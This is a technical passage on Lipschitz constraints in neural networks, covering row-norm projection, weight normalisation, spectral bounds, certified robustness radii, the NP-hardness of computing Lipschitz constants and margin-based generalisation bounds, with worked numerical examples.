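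A pooling layer's norm depends on the operation and its windows. Averaging over separate $2\times2$ windows has a norm of one half, which meets a limit of 1 but makes the layer less sensitive than that limit allows. Max pooling with overlapping windows can exceed 1. With $3\times3$ windows that move two pixels at a time, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so a change to it can double in length. Summing over a whole image can give an even larger norm. The residual discriminator that Miyato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 sums each channel over an $8\times8$ grid before its last layer, which can multiply the length of a change by 8.

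Coding errors can also break the limit, so *Orthogonium* checks its layers numerically. For convolutions, it writes out the full matrix on $8\times8$ images and computes the singular values. For activations, it computes the matrix of derivatives at random inputs. These tests caught a mistake in a published activation, Householder, where a missing factor of $1/\sqrt2$ had raised the Lipschitz constant from 1 to $\sqrt2$. Boissin and colleagues also found that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding, while its code pads images with zeros. They consider the effect on the layer's Lipschitz constant hard to determine.

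## Constraining the norms of rows

The row norms of a weight matrix are easier to control than its singular values, because each row's norm depends only on that row's entries. "Row normalisation" can mean constraining either the 1-norm or the 2-norm of each row. Limiting the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute weights, gives an exact bound on the layer's $\ell_\infty$ operator norm, which is the most the layer can amplify the largest coordinate change. Fixing the 2-norm, as weight normalisation does, helps optimisation but lets both the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm and the spectral norm exceed 1.

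### Projecting rows onto a 1-norm limit

To keep a layer's $\ell_\infty$ norm at or below $\lambda$, Gouk and colleagues rescale the whole matrix whenever its largest row 1-norm exceeds $\lambda$, which also shrinks rows that were already within the limit. Projection treats each row separately, leaving rows within the limit unchanged and replacing any other row with the closest vector, in Euclidean distance, whose 1-norm is $\lambda$.

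*Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) shows that soft thresholding produces this closest vector. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount $\tau$ from the absolute value of every entry, keeps the signs, and sets any entry smaller than $\tau$ to zero. The remaining task is to find the $\tau$ that brings the sum down to $\lambda$. *Sparse regular variation* (2019) sets out a sorting method that Duchi and colleagues published in 2008. For a row $w$ with $d$ entries and a 1-norm above $\lambda$, it works as follows:

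1. Sort the absolute values so that $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots \ge u_d$.
2. For each $j$, compute $\tau_j = (u_1 + \dots + u_j - \lambda)/j$.
3. Find the largest $j$ for which $u_j > \tau_j$, and set $\tau = \tau_j$.
4. Replace each $w_i$ with $\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\max(|w_i| - \tau, 0)$.

For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the row is $(0.9, -0.5, 0.1, 0.05)$, whose 1-norm is 1.55. The candidate thresholds are $-0.1$, $0.2$, $0.167$ and $0.138$. The second entry exceeds its candidate in absolute value ($0.5 > 0.2$) and the third does not ($0.1 < 0.167$), so $\tau = 0.2$ and the projected row is $(0.7, -0.3, 0, 0)$. Rescaling would give $(0.58, -0.32, 0.06, 0.03)$, which is 0.37 from the original row, while the projected row is 0.30 from it.

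Sorting dominates the computation. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) gives a worst case of order $d \log d$ operations per row, and *Sparse regular variation* also describes a median-search version whose expected running time is proportional to $d$. For a related thresholding problem on a whole $m \times n$ matrix, *The fastest $\ell_{1,\infty}$ prox in the west* (2019) gives a count of order $mn \log n$ operations with sorting, but an active-set method was faster in most of the paper's tests.

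The two corrections can produce very different layers. With a limit of 1, projection turns the example matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$ into the identity matrix, because the rows' thresholds are 2 and 4. Rescaling divides every entry by 9, which leaves row sums of 0.33 and 1. Gouk and colleagues describe their rescaled matrix as the closest one within the limit, but they measure distance in the operator norm, where ties are common. Both results here are at distance 8 from the original in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and projection is closer in the Frobenius norm (6.00 against 6.29).

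### Why the projected rows are sparse

Rescaling multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it never creates a zero, whereas soft thresholding reduces every weight's magnitude by the same amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose a row has 512 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/16, a common starting scale for ReLU layers. Its 1-norm is about 25.5, and soft thresholding it to a 1-norm of 1 leaves only about 40 nonzero weights.

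A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if the next gradient step pushes it past the threshold. Once training settles with a row at its limit, the loss gradient has the same absolute value for every non-zero weight in the row, and an equal or smaller absolute value for the zeroed ones. An input therefore stays disconnected unless using it would reduce the loss at least as fast as using the inputs already connected, so the row's limited norm goes to the most useful inputs. The resulting sparsity makes the layer easier to store and perhaps to interpret, but it puts a unit that needs weak evidence from many pixels at a disadvantage.

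A penalty gives a softer version of the same pressure. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, add the average 1-norm or $\ell_\infty$ norm of the layers to the loss and call the method norm decay. For the $\ell_\infty$ version, the penalty's gradient is $\pm1$ on the non-zero weights of the row with the largest sum and zero elsewhere. The largest row can change after any update, which makes this gradient jump, so they use a moving average of it. The penalty sometimes helped ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. A VGG-11 network went from 90.4% to 91.8% with the strongest $\ell_\infty$ penalty, while a ResNet-18 went from 93.2% to 93.8% with a weaker one and slipped to 93.0% with the strongest. (Its effect on robustness was less encouraging.)

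### Exact norms for convolutions

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a convolution is much easier to compute than its spectral norm. Each row of the full matrix describes how one output pixel depends on the image, and it contains the weights of one output channel's kernel. A pixel at the edge may miss some of those weights because its window overlaps the padding, but a window that lies inside the image uses all of them. For a kernel $K$ with output channel $i$, input channel $j$ and window position $(k, t)$, Liang and Huang therefore obtain

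$$\|\mathrm{conv}\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_{j,k,t} |K_{i,j,k,t}|.$$

The 1-norm of the layer is the largest column sum, and a column describes how one input pixel affects all the outputs. Here the stride matters. If the kernel moves two pixels at a time, a given input pixel never meets two neighbouring kernel positions in the same channel. Liang and Huang group the window positions by their remainders after division by the stride, and then take the group and input channel with the largest sum:

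$$\|\mathrm{conv}\|_1 = \max_j \max_{A} \sum_{(k,t) \in A} \sum_i |K_{i,j,k,t}|.$$

Each $A$ is one such group. Both formulas are exact under zero padding if the kernel fits inside the image. For the one-dimensional kernel $(1, 2, 3)$ with stride 1, both norms are 6. With stride 2, each input value is multiplied either by the weights 1 and 3 or only by the weight 2, so the 1-norm drops to 4, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm stays at 6. Liang and Huang criticise Gouk and colleagues for ignoring strides and padding, but the correction changes only the formula for the 1-norm.

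For a $5\times5$ kernel with 512 input and 256 output channels, Liang and Huang computed the $\ell_\infty$ norm 100 times in 0.018 seconds. Computing the spectral norm took 255 seconds with power iteration on the true convolution and 523 seconds with the Fourier method. The difference is smaller during training, because spectral normalisation runs only one round of power iteration per update and applies it to the much smaller reshaped kernel.

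The choice of norm seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. When Gouk and colleagues trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, accuracy rose from 90.45% without a limit to 92.05% with a 1-norm limit, 93.25% with a spectral limit and 92.79% with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network scored 78.30% without a limit, and 78.67%, 78.98% and 79.06% with the three limits in the same order.

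In another experiment, Gouk and colleagues fitted a function of a single variable, where all three norms reduce to the absolute value, yet the same $\lambda$ produced visibly different fits. They suspect this is because the norms permit different sets of weight matrices. For instance, if the first layer maps one input to 1,000 units, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1 allows every weight to equal 1, while a 1-norm limit of 1 requires the absolute weights to add up to at most 1.

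### Weight normalisation

Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, replace each row $w$ with

$$w = \frac{g}{\|v\|_2}\, v$$

and train the vector $v$ and the number $g$ instead of $w$. The row's length is then $|g|$, whatever $v$ is. Their aim was faster training. The gradient with respect to $v$ is always perpendicular to $v$, so a plain gradient step can only lengthen $v$, and a longer $v$ turns more slowly in response to later steps. If the learning rate is too high, $v$ grows until the effective step is reasonable. On CIFAR-10, weight normalisation sped up training without noticeable extra computation, and the final test error (8.46%) was about the same as with ordinary weights (8.43%).

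Nothing in this method limits any norm, because training can make $g$ as large as it likes. When Miyato and colleagues compared it with spectral normalisation, they fixed $g$ at 1 to avoid openly violating the Lipschitz condition. Even then, the spectral norm can exceed 1. Normalising the rows of the example matrix gives

$$\bar W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.625 & 0.781 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar W \bar W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.625 \\ 0.625 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

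The eigenvalues of $\bar W \bar W^\top$ are 1.625 and 0.375, so the singular values are 1.27 and 0.61. The larger one, which is the spectral norm, is above 1 because the rows are not perpendicular. Perpendicular unit rows would give a spectral norm of 1, and $n$ identical unit rows would give the $\sqrt n$ mentioned earlier. In the seven convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 discriminator that Miyato and colleagues used, the reshaped kernels have between 64 and 512 rows. With unit rows, the product of their spectral norms could range from about 1.5 to about 47 million. The product cannot be as low as 1 because the first kernel has 64 rows but only 27 columns, so its rows cannot all be perpendicular.

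Unit rows limit how much a layer's output can change, but the input and output changes are measured in different norms. Luo and colleagues define a constant $K_{p\to q}$ that bounds the output change in the $\ell_q$ norm relative to the input change in the $\ell_p$ norm, a definition they call non-standard but useful for certification. The largest row 2-norm is exactly $K_{2\to\infty}$, so with unit rows, no output coordinate changes by more than the Euclidean length of the input change. This bound can't be applied layer after layer, because it requires a limit on the Euclidean length of each layer's input change, and the previous layer's bound limits only the largest coordinate change. But if the first layer has row 2-norms of at most 1, every later layer has row 1-norms of at most 1, and the activations are 1-Lipschitz, no score can change by more than the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

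### Does weight normalisation favour rank-one matrices?

Miyato and colleagues object to weight normalisation for a different reason. The squared singular values of a matrix with $m$ unit rows add up to $m$, so increasing one singular value must reduce others. To respond strongly to its input, a discriminator would benefit from a large $\|\bar W h\|_2$. For a fixed unit vector $h$, the maximum is $\sqrt m$, which occurs when every row equals $h$ or $-h$. The matrix then has rank one, so it passes on a single feature of its input, and the generator only has to match the data in that feature. Spectral normalisation avoids this trade-off because raising one singular value to 1 does not reduce the others.

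The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what training rewards. A discriminator processes many hidden vectors rather than one fixed $h$. If these vectors vary equally in all directions, every unit row contributes the same average squared output, and a rank-one matrix has no advantage. If they vary mostly in one direction, a row's average squared output grows as the row turns towards that direction. The discriminator is also trained to separate real from generated samples, which is only loosely related to producing long output vectors. The argument therefore gives a reason why training might favour low rank, but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

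The observations fit the prediction. In the first five layers of the best discriminators that Miyato and colleagues trained, weight normalisation had concentrated the squared singular values on a few components, while spectral normalisation had left them more evenly spread. Weight normalisation also produced worse images when the discriminator was updated more times per generator update, as one would expect if further training brought the discriminator closer to a harmful optimum.

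The concentration of singular values was observed, but its cause and the claim that low rank made the images worse are only plausible inferences. The weight-normalised layers could also have much larger spectral norms, and none of the experiments varied the rank while holding the spectral norm fixed. More features are also not always better. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 output channels, spectral normalisation itself favoured fewer than 100 dimensions, and a penalty that pushed all singular values towards 1 did worse as that layer became wider.

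### Bounding the spectral norm with row and column sums

Row sums can bound the spectral norm if one combines them with column sums:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|W\|_1 \|W\|_\infty}.$$

To prove that $\sigma_1^2 \le \|W\|_1\|W\|_\infty$, let $z$ be the input direction that $W$ stretches most, so that $W^\top W z = \sigma_1^2 z$. Taking 1-norms gives $\sigma_1^2\|z\|_1 \le \|W^\top\|_1\|W\|_1\|z\|_1$. Since transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns, $\|W^\top\|_1 = \|W\|_\infty$, and dividing by $\|z\|_1$ gives the bound.

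For the example matrix, the largest column sum is 7 and the largest row sum is 9, so the bound is $\sqrt{63} = 7.94$. The true norm is 6.71, so the Frobenius norm of 7.07 is closer. The bound is exact for the identity matrix, where the Frobenius norm is far too large. The bound is loosest for orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same size. A $64\times64$ matrix with entries $\pm1/8$ and perpendicular rows has a spectral norm of 1, but its row and column sums are all 8, so dividing the matrix by the bound would make it shrink every input to an eighth of its length.

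In *Spectral Bounding*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) used this bound in the critic of a Wasserstein generative adversarial network. Their method divides a layer's matrix by the bound whenever the bound exceeds a chosen limit. They report better images than with spectral normalisation, measured by Inception score, which uses a trained classifier to rate the clarity and variety of generated images. Over five trials on CIFAR-10, the mean score was 4.00 (standard deviation 0.17) for spectral bounding and 3.88 (0.14) for spectral normalisation. On small ImageNet images, the means were 3.87 (0.23) and 3.78 (0.22).

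Five trials are too few to settle differences this small, and the comparison was uneven. All the methods also used a penalty that pushes the critic's gradient towards length 1, but Zhang and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 with spectral bounding and 10 with spectral normalisation. The networks had 8 base channels instead of the standard 64, which helps explain why the scores are far below the 7.42 that Miyato and colleagues reported for spectral normalisation. The computational saving was also modest. The timing chart for the five methods runs only from 0.16 to 0.172 seconds.

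The experiments did not strictly satisfy the 1-Lipschitz property, despite the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 2 per layer and applied it to reshaped kernels. Each of the three convolutions uses a $5\times5$ kernel that moves two pixels at a time, so a pixel can appear in nine windows and the true norm can be up to three times the reshaped norm. The guaranteed Lipschitz bound for the three layers together is therefore $(2 \times 3)^3 = 216$, before counting the final dense layer.

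Liang and Huang's formulas would remove the reshaping error with almost no extra computation. For the kernel $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$, the reshaped matrix has a 1-norm of 0.58 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.73, so spectral bounding with a limit of 1 leaves the kernel unchanged. The convolution itself has a 1-norm and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.73, which give a bound of 1.73, equal to the true spectral norm. The bound ignores signs, so it can be loose when some weights are negative. For $(1, 1, -1)$, the bound is 3, but the true norm is at most 2.24.

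### Choosing a norm for the threat

| Constraint on an $m \times n$ matrix | Main computation | Guarantee | Possible spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row 1-norm at most 1 | Row sums, plus a sort for each row over the limit | Largest coordinate change does not grow | Up to $\sqrt m$ |
| Every row 2-norm equal to 1 | Row sums of squares | No output coordinate moves by more than the input's Euclidean change | From $\max(1, \sqrt{m/n})$ to $\sqrt m$ |
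| $\sqrt{\|W\|_1\|W\|_\infty}$ at most 1 | Row and column sums | Euclidean length does not grow | At most 1, often well below |
| Division by a power-iteration estimate | Two matrix–vector products per round | Euclidean length grows little, if the estimate is good | 1 or slightly above |

Liang and Huang argue that the 1-norm and $\ell_\infty$ norm can do the same job as the spectral norm, because each norm bounds the others up to a factor. For an $m \times n$ matrix,

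$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\|W\|_\infty \le \|W\|_2 \le \sqrt m\,\|W\|_\infty.$$

These factors are too large to ignore. A convolution with 64 channels in and out on $32\times32$ images has $m = n = 65{,}536$, so both square roots are 256. The bound that combines row and column sums is tighter. If each output channel's absolute weights sum to at most 1, no column sum exceeds 64, so the spectral norm is at most $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A layer that copies one input channel 64 times reaches this bound. Even a factor of 8 becomes far too large when multiplied across layers, so it is better to use one norm throughout the network and convert once, at the input.

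For an input with $d$ coordinates, $\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|x\|_\infty$. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Stability against every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5 therefore guarantees stability only when each coordinate changes by at most 0.009, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Conversely, stability against all changes of up to $r$ in each coordinate implies stability against every change of Euclidean length up to $r$.

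$\ell_\infty$ limits also restrict the network more, so they are not the better choice for both threats. If a unit weights all 3,072 inputs equally and its row has a 1-norm of 1, its output changes by at most $\epsilon$ when every input changes by $\epsilon$. If the row instead has a 2-norm of 1, which a spectral limit allows, the output can change by $55\epsilon$, so the same difference between two classes can produce a much larger margin. Row 1-norm limits suit defense against an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly, while spectral limits suit defense against one whose total Euclidean change is small. A discriminator faces neither attacker, so computation and rank matter more than an exact match between the norm and a threat.

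## What theory guarantees about robustness and generalisation

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant gives two kinds of guarantee. A robustness certificate gives a distance around a single input within which no perturbation can change the prediction. A generalisation bound limits the error rate on new data. Certificates are easy to derive and give useful distances for networks trained under a norm constraint. Generalisation bounds help explain why some networks generalise better than others, but for networks of realistic size the bound on the error rate is usually far above 100%.

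### From margin to certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $y$ the predicted class and $M$ the margin. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $\Delta = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$, so the lead of class $y$ over another class $j$ shrinks by at most $|\Delta_y| + |\Delta_j|$. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, then

$$|\Delta_y| + |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt2\,\sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_j^2} \le \sqrt2\, L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

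In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each of the two terms is at most $L\|\delta\|_\infty$, so their sum is at most $2L\|\delta\|_\infty$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty < \frac{M}{2L},$$

where $L$ is the constant for the same norm as the perturbation. Brau and colleagues state the result for any $\ell_p$ norm, with $2^{1/q}L$ in the denominator and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The certificate takes a single forward pass, because the scores give the margin and $L$ doesn't depend on the input.

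For example, a network with $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5 has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.354. This certifies the prediction at a radius of 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424), which would need a margin of 0.6. If $L = 1$ holds in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same margin certifies the prediction against changes of up to 0.25 in every coordinate.

The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for one score rising while the other falls by the same amount. Bounding the difference between two scores directly can certify a larger radius. Suppose the last layer has rows $(0.9, 0.436)$ and $(0.9, -0.436)$, and all the earlier layers together are 1-Lipschitz. The last layer's spectral norm is 1.27, so the general certificate divides the margin by 1.80. But the difference between the scores depends only on the difference between the rows, $(0, 0.872)$, so it is enough to divide the margin by 0.872, which roughly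 doubles the radius.

The certificate also works with a local Lipschitz constant. If $L_r$ is a Lipschitz constant for inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, the prediction at $x$ is stable under perturbations up to the smaller of $r$ and $M/(\sqrt2 L_r)$. The local constant can be much smaller than the global one, but it requires a separate calculation for every input.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network can confidently misclassify an image and still have a large certified radius around it. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius.

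The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certifier. In one demonstration, the faulty code certified 98.42% of the test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than that rate allows.

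### Why a small norm proves nothing by itself

Dividing all the scores by 10 divides both $L$ and $M$ by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Dividing a trained network's last layer by an upper bound on $L$ therefore makes the network 1-Lipschitz but no more robust. A norm penalty can also lower $L$ without improving robustness if it leads training to shrink the scores.

A large margin alone is also not enough to guarantee robustness. In an example from Brau et al., an ordinary ResNet-56 classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. The network's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least $10.2/(0.07\sqrt2)$, or about 103. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

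The guarantees depend on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. A constraint helps if it holds the constant fixed while training increases the margins, and some loss functions are designed to increase them this way.

### How loose the product bound can be

The certificate remains valid if $L$ is replaced by an upper bound, but an overestimate shrinks the radius in proportion. The product of layer norms can overestimate $L$ badly. For example, two linear layers with matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$ each have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the second layer reverses the first layer's scaling, so together they form the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in sequence still have a constant of 1, while the bound grows to $4^{10}$, about a million.

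*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) reports a similar gap in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on two-dimensional inputs, for which a grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. They also tested SeqLip, a tighter bound that accounts for how each layer's output directions line up with the next layer's input directions.

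| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For the ten-layer network, the product bound is more than 1,100 times the grid-search value, and the SeqLip estimate is still 144 times that value. For AlexNet, the product is 36.2 million, so a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.0000002, while a single brightness step is 0.004. The product bound is too loose to certify an ordinary network after training.

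Scaman and Virmaux attribute part of the gap to misalignment between the directions that successive layers stretch most. They calculate its effect when these directions are random and each layer's other singular values are negligible. Even with the best choice of active units, the stretched direction then has a component of only about $1/\pi$ along the direction the next layer stretches most. With five layers and four activations between them, the bound is too large by a factor of at least $\pi^4$, or about 97. Trained layers meet neither condition, so they treat this as a best case for SeqLip's improvement.

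Orthogonal layers make the product of layer norms a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant because they stretch all directions equally, so misalignment between layers doesn't loosen the bound. A product of square orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so without activations the bound of 1 is exact. ReLU can still create a gap. For example, if the first matrix is the identity, the second is its negative, and ReLU follows each, the output is always zero and the true constant is 0. Activations that reorder their inputs instead of zeroing them avoid this particular loss because they preserve length.

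In 2026, Luo and colleagues extended the bound to networks whose layers branch and rejoin by addition. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add up the products. For two residual blocks whose branches have constant 0.5, the four paths contribute $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25$. Luo and colleagues also give a version that splits the network wherever all paths meet and multiplies the bounds of the pieces. This is tighter only when a better bound is available for one of the pieces. If the pieces use the same path sums, the result is identical (here $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$), although they describe this version as significantly tighter.

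### Why nobody computes the exact constant

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output, hidden unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $u_j$. At any input, the gradient is the sum of $u_j w_j over the active units, and the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum. If the vectors $w_j$ are linearly independent, every subset of units is the exact set of active units for some input. With 20 units there are about a million subsets to compare, and with 100 units about $10^{30}$.

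Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. They reduce a known hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, to computing a network's Lipschitz constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. The paper also gives an exact algorithm, but it cannot run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

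Even for a single input, deciding whether any perturbation of a given size changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete, according to Brau and colleagues.

These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a useful compromise, LipSDP, which finds tighter upper bounds by solving a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation problem over matrices). A layer-wise constraint instead restricts training to networks for which the simple bound is already small, which a better estimator cannot do.

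### Margin bounds on test error

The best-known generalisation bound based on layer norms is due to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $X$ the matrix of training inputs and $H$ the largest layer width, counting the input. For 1-Lipschitz activations, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

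$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_F\, C}{\gamma N}\ln H + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples on which the correct class fails to lead by more than $\gamma$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The complexity $C$ is

$$C = \prod_k \|W_k\|_2 \left(\sum_k \left(\frac{s_k}{\|W_k\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

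The first factor is the usual product of spectral norms. In the second, $s_k$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W_k - M_k$, where $M_k$ is a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero or the identity.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the test distribution and that each activation function maps zero to zero. It holds for all weight matrices and all $\gamma$ at once, so one can apply it after training.

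The proof approximates every possible network by one from a finite list. Replacing a layer's matrix with the corresponding matrix from a nearby network on the list introduces an error, which the later layers amplify by at most the product of their spectral norms. Smaller norms permit a coarser and therefore shorter list, and a network from a shorter list has less freedom to fit the training set by chance.

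Dividing by $\gamma$ is essential for the same reason that the certificate divides the margin by $L$. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that if a bound used margins but ignored the size of the weights, multiplying the last layer by a large number would seem to guarantee perfect generalisation without changing any prediction.

For a realistic network, the bound's numerical value is uninformative. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has seven hidden layers, each with 1,000 perpendicular unit rows, and a last layer with ten. Its product of spectral norms is 1, the smallest that orthogonal layers allow. With zero reference matrices, each hidden layer has $s_k = 1{,}000$, and $C$ is about 18,700. If the images have a typical length of 28 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the complexity term for 50,000 images is about 37,000 before any hidden constants, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.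 The term shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so reducing it to 1 would take about 70 trillion images.

This example also shows that the matrices that tighten certificates can loosen generalisation bounds. At a given spectral norm, $s_k$ is largest when the rows are perpendicular and of equal length. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and spectral norm 1, $s_k$ is 1,000 in that case, but only 32 if the rows are identical. Orthogonal layers therefore tighten the certificate but give the largest possible correction factor in the generalisation bound. A different choice of $M_k$ can reduce that factor if the trained weights stay close to it.

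Bartlett and colleagues used the bound mainly to compare networks. They trained AlexNet without regularisation on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, but it kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The normalised margins were much larger on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, and random labels made them smaller on both datasets. Weight decay hardly changed them. The results suggest that the normalised margin measures something relevant to generalisation, but experiments on a few datasets with one architecture cannot show that lowering the spectral norms would reduce test error.

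They also prove a lower bound showing that limiting only the product of spectral norms leaves a class whose capacity to fit random labels grows at least in proportion to that product. Any bound of this kind must therefore include the product. The lower bound doesn't include the correction factor, so it leaves open how much of that factor is necessary.

### When spectral limits are not enough

A small Lipschitz constant alone is weak evidence that a network will generalise. If the training inputs are all at least $2\gamma$ apart, then for any choice of binary labels, including random ones, some 1-Lipschitz function equals $\gamma$ on every training input in one class and $-\gamma$ on every training input in the other.

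A network with small spectral norms can behave the same way. One example has a hidden ReLU layer whose weights are the $64\times64$ matrix from the previous section, which has entries $\pm1/8$, perpendicular rows and spectral norm 1. We can choose the signs so that every column has at least 32 positive entries, and we set every output weight to $1/8$. If the input is the $j$-th unit vector, the hidden layer returns the positive part of column $j$, and the output is at least $32 \times \tfrac18 \times \tfrac18 = 0.5$. Setting column $j$ to zero changes that output to 0 without increasing the spectral norm.

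A threshold of 0.25 then separates the 64 inputs according to any labelling, although both layers have norm at most 1. By contrast, a linear function with weights of length 1 can reach 0.5 on at most four of these inputs. If data are drawn uniformly from the 64 inputs and the training set has 32 examples, some network of this form fits every training example and is wrong at least half the time on new draws. The same construction works at larger widths, so no fixed number of examples rules this out for every width.

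Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved a general result of this kind in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), for networks with a single output and inputs of bounded Euclidean length. The result concerns uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every network in the class at once. Limiting the hidden layer's Frobenius norm is enough to guarantee this independently of width, but limiting its spectral norm is not. In the construction above, the Frobenius norm can reach 8 and grows with the square root of the width. They also show that limiting the spectral norm is enough for sufficiently smooth activations and for certain convolutional networks. Their negative result concerns the worst network in the class, which gradient descent may not find.

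Luo and colleagues point to newer, path-based bounds that Gonon and colleagues published in 2025. These apply to networks with arbitrary branching and stay the same if one multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by it. Luo and colleagues also derive their own bound on the gap between test and training error. It is proportional to the Lipschitz constant but contains no term that shrinks as the training set grows, so it cannot explain why more data helps.

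### Generalisation under attack

A network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on attacked test images. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett studied this problem for $\ell_\infty$ attacks in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2019). Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, functions in a class can match random $\pm 1$ labels, and it bounds the gap between training and test error.

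For a linear classifier with weights $w$, an attack of size $\epsilon$ lowers the margin by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which adds at most $\epsilon \max\|w\|_1/\sqrt N$ to the Rademacher complexity. Limiting $\|w\|_1$ to $B$ during training keeps this addition to at most $\epsilon B/\sqrt N$ at any input dimension. If training limits only the Euclidean length of $w$ to $B$, $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $B\sqrt d$ for $d$ inputs, so the addition can grow with the dimension.

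Yin and colleagues prove that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable for linear classifiers without a 1-norm limit, and that it also occurs for neural networks. For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, they derive a margin bound for a surrogate of the exact worst-case loss. They conclude only that 1-norm limits on the weight matrices might improve generalisation under attack. Farnia and colleagues have extended a margin bound based on spectral norms to adversarial error.

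The dimension term may matter less for images than its growth suggests, because an image's Euclidean norm also grows with $\sqrt d$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 3,072 inputs, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is 1.74, while a typical CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28. With a Euclidean limit on the weights, the attack adds only about 6% to the linear classifier's complexity bound. This increase is too small to explain a large gap between robust training and test accuracy, so any such gap in deep networks must depend on something the linear calculation leaves out.

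## What theory says norm constraints cost in expressiveness

A norm constraint excludes every function steeper than its limit. It can also exclude functions within the limit, because some combinations of layers and activations can't represent them without losing some of the allowed slope. Even when a smooth function fits the data, representing it may take a much larger network.

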